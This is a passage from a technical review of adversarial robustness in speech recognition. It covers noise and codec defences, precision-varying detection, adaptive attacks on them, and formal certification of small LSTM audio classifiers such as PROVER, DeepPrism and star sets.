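| Vocoder and noise in training | 37% / 102% | 16% / 102% |
| The same, with an attacker who knows the vocoder | 98% / 93% | not tested |

Noise kept the attacker's sentence out of most Deep Speech 2 transcripts but did not restore the speaker's words. The vocoder recovered many of those words. When the attacker also computed gradients through the vocoder, the transcript became useless again, although it still didn't contain the attacker's chosen sentence. That last result comes from a search of 125 steps, compared with the 5,000 that Qin and colleagues used.

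Noise seems to protect the recurrent network from targeted attacks far better than it protects the transformer (87% against 26%). But the attack on the transformer started with a perturbation cap 75 times as high, so its perturbations were probably louder and would survive more noise.

Without defences, seven steps of PGD with a cap of 0.01 raised Deep Speech 2's error rate to 97.5% and the transformer's to only 22.6%. A single step raised the transformer's error rate to 65.3%, and a single step doing more harm than an iterative attack is one of the signs of gradient obfuscation. When Żelasko and colleagues retrained the transformer without label smoothing, a technique that discourages full certainty during training, its error rate was 22.2% after one step and 58.6% after seven. Much of the transformer's advantage over the recurrent network under PGD therefore seems to come from label smoothing,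 which makes it harder for the attack to find effective perturbations.

### Training on noise, and on attacks

Noise-augmented training has an advantage for anyone trying to evaluate it. It adds no extra component for the attacker to overlook, so an ordinary white-box attack is already an informed one. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four designs on 100 hours of LibriSpeech in three ways: on unmodified speech, with changes of speed, and with speed changes, background noise and echoes together. They made 300 targeted examples for each model. The table gives the average segmental SNR, where a lower value means that the attacker needed more noise:

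| Model | Unmodified speech | Speed changes | Speed, noise and echoes | Attack success, unmodified → all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent attention model, 5,000 word pieces | 9.3 dB | 9.5 dB | 6.7 dB | 88% → 74% |
| Recurrent attention model, 1,000 word pieces | 19.4 dB | 18.8 dB | 15.9 dB | 98% → 96% |
| Transformer | 28.9 dB | 27.2 dB | 27.6 dB | 100% → 100% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 18.5 dB | 14.1 dB | 18.3 dB | 100% → 100% |

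The two recurrent models gained about 3 dB from the full treatment, while the others gained about 1 dB or less. Pizzi and colleagues point out that the recurrent models had few pretrained parts and so had more to learn from the noisy data, an explanation that does not depend on recurrence.

I would not lean on the 3 dB much in any case.

Each figure comes from a single training run. Speed augmentation alone changed Wav2Vec 2.0's result by more than 4 dB, but the effect disappeared when noise and echoes were added. The two recurrent models share a design and differ mainly in their vocabulary and language model, yet their results are 10 dB apart without any augmentation. The gap between the 1,000-piece model and the transformer is about the same size.

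Adversarial training goes further, but it takes a lot of computation. At three minutes per clip, running Carlini and Wagner's attack once on each of LibriSpeech's 281,241 training recordings would take one graphics card about 19 months, and the perturbations go out of date as the network changes. Researchers therefore train on faster attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues warn that a model trained on a weak attack will not resist a stronger one. TransferBreaker avoids part of the computation by using a fixed public model.

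### Changing the arithmetic

Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, vary the precision of the network's arithmetic without changing the audio. Graphics cards can run the same network with 32-bit numbers or with either of two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, which round more coarsely. The transcript of clean audio rarely depends on this rounding, but a perturbation that only just works may fail when the rounding changes.

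The tests covered a recurrent attention model, a Wav2Vec-based CTC model, a transformer and Whisper. When the precision was chosen at random for each clip, the error rate measured against the attacker's sentence rose from about zero to between 19% and 41% on the English recurrent models, compared with 10% to 14% on the CTC models and 27% to 52% on Whisper. These figures show only that the transcripts no longer fully matched the attacker's sentence. The paper doesn't report how much of the speaker's sentence the models recovered.

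The paper describes the loss of accuracy on clean speech as negligible. This is true of most of the models, but one recurrent model trained in FP16 had a word error rate of 2.9% in that format and 5.8% in BF16.

A detector based on the same idea transcribes the clip at all three precisions and measures how much the transcripts disagree. Against attackers unaware of the detector, it did best on the recurrent models, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98, and worst on the transformers, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The half-clip test reached AUCs of only 0.81 to 0.83 on the same recurrent models and failed completely on utterances of one or two words.

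An adaptive attacker optimises the perturbation for all three precisions at once. This worked every time and brought the AUC to between 0.47 and 0.48, while adding only about 1 to 2 dB of noise. Pizarro and colleagues then combined their method with DistriBlock's entropy score. Beating the strongest combination required plainly audible perturbations, with a segmental SNR between −0.5 and 3.6 dB. They report these adaptive results only for German CTC models, so nobody knows how much noise an attacker would need to beat the combination on a recurrent model.

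The attacker may also not need so much noise. In the original DistriBlock study, the adaptive attack on a German Wav2Vec model ended at −12 dB. The 2026 attack on similar models stayed at about 15 dB and still reduced DistriBlock's AUC to roughly 0.7. The two studies used different clips and measures of detection, and an AUC of 0.7 is still better than chance. But the 27 dB difference suggests that much of the noise in the earlier study came from the attack method and was not needed to evade the detector.

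### Neural audio codecs

A neural audio codec compresses sound with a trained network. The encoder turns the audio into vectors, and the codec replaces each vector with entries from a series of fixed lists called codebooks. The first entry approximates the vector, and each later entry approximates the remaining error.

For example, a codec might encode the value 0.83 with a first codebook {0, 1} and a second codebook {−0.2, 0, 0.2}. It picks 1 from the first, which leaves −0.17, then picks −0.2 from the second, so it returns 0.8. If an attacker raises the value to 0.85, the codec makes the same choices and again returns 0.8, which erases the perturbation. A third codebook fine enough to distinguish a remainder of 0.03 from one of 0.05 would let the perturbation through. Using fewer codebooks removes more of the perturbation, but also more of the speech.

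*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tests three neural codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, as defences for Whisper and Wav2Vec 2.0. All the attacks were untargeted, and neither transcriber is recurrent. Under a PGD attack designed without knowledge of the defence, with perturbations capped at 0.001, Whisper's error rate was 38.5% without a codec, 19% to 20% with MP3 or the conventional codec Opus, and 9% to 11% with the neural codecs. The neural codecs worked best with an intermediate number of codebooks.

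Choosing the nearest codebook entry has no useful gradient, so an adaptive attacker needs a substitute. The usual one treats the whole codec as if it returned its input unchanged. Prescott and colleagues found that this makes the defence look better than it is. Their stronger attack replaces the choice of one entry with a weighted average of all of them,

w_j = exp(−‖r − e_j‖²/τ) / Σ_i exp(−‖r − e_i‖²/τ),

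where r is the vector to approximate, e_j is an entry, and a small τ puts nearly all the weight on the closest one. The attacker lowers τ during the search, so the average gradually approaches the codec's real choice. Under this attack, the advantage of an intermediate number of codebooks largely disappeared. Prescott and colleagues used one fixed schedule for τ with every codec and don't present the result as a worst case, so an attacker who tunes the schedule to a particular codec may do better still.

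## Proven limits for small speech LSTMs

Even if a model withstands every attack tried, a better search may still find a perturbation that works. A certificate rules this out by proving that no perturbation within a stated size can change the model's output on a given input.

A failed proof does not show that an input is vulnerable, just as a failed attack does not show that it is robust. Verifiers, the programs that look for proofs, rely on cautious approximations, so they fail on many inputs that are in fact robust. For an LSTM that classifies images of handwritten digits, the PROVER verifier, introduced in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), certified 63 of 100 images. A later verifier, from *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024), certified 84. A PGD attack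 changed the label of only two, which leaves 14 images neither certified nor successfully attacked.

Verifiers can also have bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that earlier certification programs had errors an attacker could exploit. Attacks are a useful check on a verifier's results. Shi and colleagues point to a verifier that certified 96 of 100 images on a network where PGD had found working perturbations for eight of them, so at least four of the certificates must be false.

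### Enclosing every allowed recording

If an attacker can change each sample by at most ε, there are too many possible recordings to test them all. Even with three allowed values per sample, a clip of 3,000 samples has about 10¹⁴³¹ versions. Bound propagation instead encloses all the possible recordings in one simple shape and, for each operation in the network, computes a shape that is certain to contain every result.

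PROVER starts with the raw samples S, and arranges the feature extraction as

X = log((S M₁)² M₂),

where the square and the logarithm apply to each entry separately. The matrix M₁ combines the windowing and the Fourier transform, and M₂ is the mel filter bank. Multiplying by a matrix is linear, so it adds no error. For the square and the logarithm, the verifier encloses the curve between two straight lines. If v lies between 1 and 3, for example, v² lies between 4v − 4 and 4v − 3.

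Keeping the lines, and not just the smallest and largest values, preserves how quantities depend on each other. Suppose two classes have the scores v + 1 and v, where v is between 1 and 3. Their ranges, 2 to 4 and 1 to 3, overlap, although the first class always scores 1 higher. Subtracting the two expressions recovers that margin. When Ryou and colleagues used plain ranges for the square and the logarithm, the share of spoken digits that a basic version of PROVER could certify fell from 86% to 61% at −90 dB, and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB.

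The verifier then passes the enclosure through the LSTM one time step at a time. For each incorrect label, it computes the smallest possible value of the correct label's score minus that label's score. If all these differences are positive, no allowed perturbation can change the label.

### Why the bounds loosen

An LSTM multiplies gates by other values, and these products are harder to enclose than a single curve. Take σ(x) tanh(y), which gives the LSTM's output, with x as the input to the output gate and y as the state. If both lie between −1 and 1, flat planes can enclose the surface like this:

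−0.10x + 0.28y − 0.18 ≤ σ(x) tanh(y) ≤ 0.10x + 0.28y + 0.18.

At x = y = 0 the product is 0, but the bounds allow anything from −0.18 to 0.18. Other planes can't do noticeably better there, because the surface is 0.56 at (1, 1) and −0.20 at (−1, −1), and halfway between those points an upper plane must be at least as high as their average, 0.18. When x and y are limited to between −0.1 and 0.1, the gap at the centre shrinks from 0.36 to about 0.005, so the gap grows much faster than the input range.

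Recurrence is difficult for a verifier because the gap at one step widens the range of the state that enters the next, and a wider range means looser planes. If each step made the enclosure just 10% too wide, it would be about 4 times too wide after 15 steps. The enclosure may soon include every output the LSTM can produce, and then it cannot be used to prove robustness.

The experiments fit this explanation. PROVER certified 91% of images on a 32-unit LSTM when each image was cut into four slices, but only 63% with seven slices. Widening the four-slice network to 128 units did not lower the certified share, which was 95%.

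A verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting a range in two and proving each half separately. Lin and Hong (2026) tested this on small image LSTMs in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*. For an eight-unit network, splitting made 38 of 49 failed proofs succeed when the sequence had two steps, but only 15 of 50 when it had seven. Each split can double the number of cases, so splitting every range quickly becomes impractical.

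### Spoken digits and commands

PROVER finds each plane by sampling 100 points on the surface and solving a linear program for the plane closest to those points that doesn't cross them. The plane might still cross the surface elsewhere, so PROVER calculates the largest violation exactly and shifts the plane by that amount.

The tightest plane for one product isn't always the best one for the whole proof. An optimised version of PROVER therefore computes five candidate planes for each bound and uses gradient descent to find the weighted average that gives the correct label the largest guaranteed margin. A weighted average of valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the proof holds whatever the weights.

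Ryou and colleagues tested both versions on a spoken-digit classifier with two LSTM layers of 32 units each, which labelled 83.6% of recordings correctly. The recordings averaged 14.7 frames, or less than 0.4 seconds of audio. At −70 dB, the optimised version certified twice as many recordings as the version that used only linear programming.

The second classifier had two layers of 50 units and recognised 35 spoken commands with 80% accuracy. For this network, the optimised version certified 75% of recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. Ryou and colleagues attribute the lower rates partly to the number of labels, since the correct one must score higher than 34 others instead of nine. They tested only recordings that the network labelled correctly. If these were typical of all the recordings it labels correctly, about 37% of all commands would be both correctly labelled and certified at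 −100 dB.

### Better planes

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, choose the planes differently. The upper and lower planes and the limits on x and y enclose a truncated prism, a box with slanted ends. Their verifier, DeepPrism, minimises a weighted sum of two quantities, one that determines the prism's volume and one that tracks its surface area.

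They argue that treating the planes as a pair makes the enclosure tighter. But their objective is a sum of one part for each plane, and no constraint links the two, so solving for each plane separately would give the same answer. PROVER's objective also approaches the volume as it samples more points. Any gain must therefore come from the preference for flatter planes and from less dependence on which points the program samples.

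The gain on speech was small. With one plane per bound, DeepPrism certified 46% of commands at −100 dB, compared with 44% for PROVER, and 72% of digits at −80 dB, compared with 70%. Dividing each surface into 16 rectangles and combining their planes raised the share of commands certified at −100 dB to 67%, but took about 30 times as long. Lin and colleagues describe a sample of 100 and a limit of 120 seconds for their image tests. The time limit can't have applied to the speech tests, because many of their reported running times are longer.

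### Star sets

Pal and Johnson (2023), in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, use a different kind of enclosure called a star set. It contains every point c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, where c is the centre, the v's are direction vectors, and linear inequalities limit the weights α. They applied star sets to an LSTM that tells white, pink and brown noise apart, and to two networks trained on recordings of Japanese vowels. The nine classes in the vowel data appear to be the nine speakers, although the paper calls them vowels.

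On the plain LSTM, all correctly classified vowel recordings were reported as robust to perturbations of a single time step, at every size tested. When the perturbation affected all features at all time steps, the robust share fell from 75% to 8% as the limit on its size rose from 50% to 90% of the mean feature value.

These limits apply to the extracted features, so they have no fixed equivalent in decibels. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* that the feature extraction is nonlinear and discards information, so a region around the features does not correspond to a region of the same shape around the waveform.

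The proofs themselves have a more serious problem. The paper's rule for multiplying two star sets, which an LSTM needs at every step, leaves out terms. The product (2 + a)(3 + b) equals 6 + 3a + 2b + ab, but the printed rule keeps the 6 and carries over a and b without multiplying them by the other factor. If the software follows that rule, its enclosures can miss outputs that the network produces. Oddly, at the 50% limit, more vowel recordings also counted as robust when all features could change (75%) than when only one could (68%), although the larger set of perturbations should be harder to withstand. Until someone resolves these problems, the percentages are weak evidence.

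### How small the certified changes are

PROVER measures a perturbation by its peak relative to the peak of the speech, as Carlini and Wagner did, so the decibel figures are directly comparable. Their successful attacks on DeepSpeech averaged −31 dB. A limit of −70 dB allows an amplitude about 89 times smaller than that, and a limit of −100 dB about 2,800 times smaller.

These limits leave almost no room to change 16-bit audio, where each sample is a whole number. The certified shares below are for DeepPrism with 16 rectangles, assuming that it uses PROVER's decibel scale.

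| Limit | Largest change if speech peaks at 10,000 | Largest change at full scale | Digits certified | Commands certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −80 dB | 1.0 | 3.3 | 85% | 6% |
| −90 dB | 0.3 | 1.0 | 91% | 30% |
| −100 dB | 0.1 | 0.3 | 97% | 67% |

At −100 dB, the limit is below one step of 16-bit audio, even for a recording that uses the full range. An attacker who has to save the result as a 16-bit file at the classifier's sampling rate can't make a change that small, so the certificate doesn't rule out anything this attacker could do.

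Most of the failures at −100 dB probably come from loose bounds, since changes below the rounding error of a recording seem unlikely to alter a third of the labels. The rise from 46% to 67% with finer planes supports this.

DeepSpeech is also a different kind of network, so −31 dB is only a rough benchmark for these classifiers. Vadillo and Santana's universal perturbations for spoken commands are a closer comparison, although their classifier was convolutional. These perturbations averaged −40 to −48 dB, at least 12 times the amplitude of a −70 dB perturbation. The true limit could be anywhere in the wide range between the certified sizes and those of the known attacks.

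Randomised smoothing has a similar gap on short commands. Park and colleagues certified a convolutional classifier at median SNRs of 66 to 84 dB. More recently, *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* reports a certified input limit for a spoken-dialogue model that seems much larger, at about −26 dB. However, the figure may not be on the same scale, and the paper's attacks are louder, at −20 to 0 dB.

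### From one label to a transcript

Certifying a transcript would require many more comparisons. To prove that DeepSpeech's greedy output can't change, a verifier could show that the top symbol in each frame scores higher than the other 28. At 50 frames per second, a five-second sentence would need 7,000 comparisons, and a single failure would invalidate the proof. This condition is stricter than necessary because different alignments can give the same text, but accounting for them complicates the calculation. In an attention model or a transducer, each symbol also affects later ones, so the verifier would have to follow every output it can't rule out.

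The networks also differ in size. The digit classifier has about 18,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes, while Mozilla's first DeepSpeech release had over 120 million. But PROVER also certified some inputs to a motion-sensor classifier with four LSTM layers of 256 units, so size alone may not be the main obstacle. Input length probably matters more. A five-second sentence has 250 frames in DeepSpeech, about 17 times as many as the average digit recording.

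Replacing the LSTM with a transformer would avoid the accumulation over time steps, but it wouldn't make a large transcriber easy to certify. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026), which certifies a language detector built on speech features, warns that bounds for deep transformer encoders can be highly pessimistic. Small transformers did better than small LSTMs in tests by Shi and colleagues. Of the images that neither a simpler verifier nor an attack could settle, they certified between 73% and 90% on four transformers, compared with 20% and 14% on two LSTMs. The simpler verifier may have left harder cases for one design than for the other, so the comparison is only suggestive. It also measures how easily the networks can be certified, which could differ from how easily they can be fooled.

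Training could help. Shi and colleagues trained these networks on adversarial examples because, without robust training, proofs are possible only for much smaller perturbations.

Even a much larger certified size would not necessarily cover the perturbations people can't hear. PROVER and DeepPrism apply the same cap to every sample, but a masked perturbation can be loud beneath a vowel and must be very quiet in a pause. A single cap high enough to cover the loud part would also allow audible noise in the pauses, which the verifier would have to prove harmless too. Bound propagation doesn't require equal caps, so a verifier could in principle allow more change where the speech is loud.
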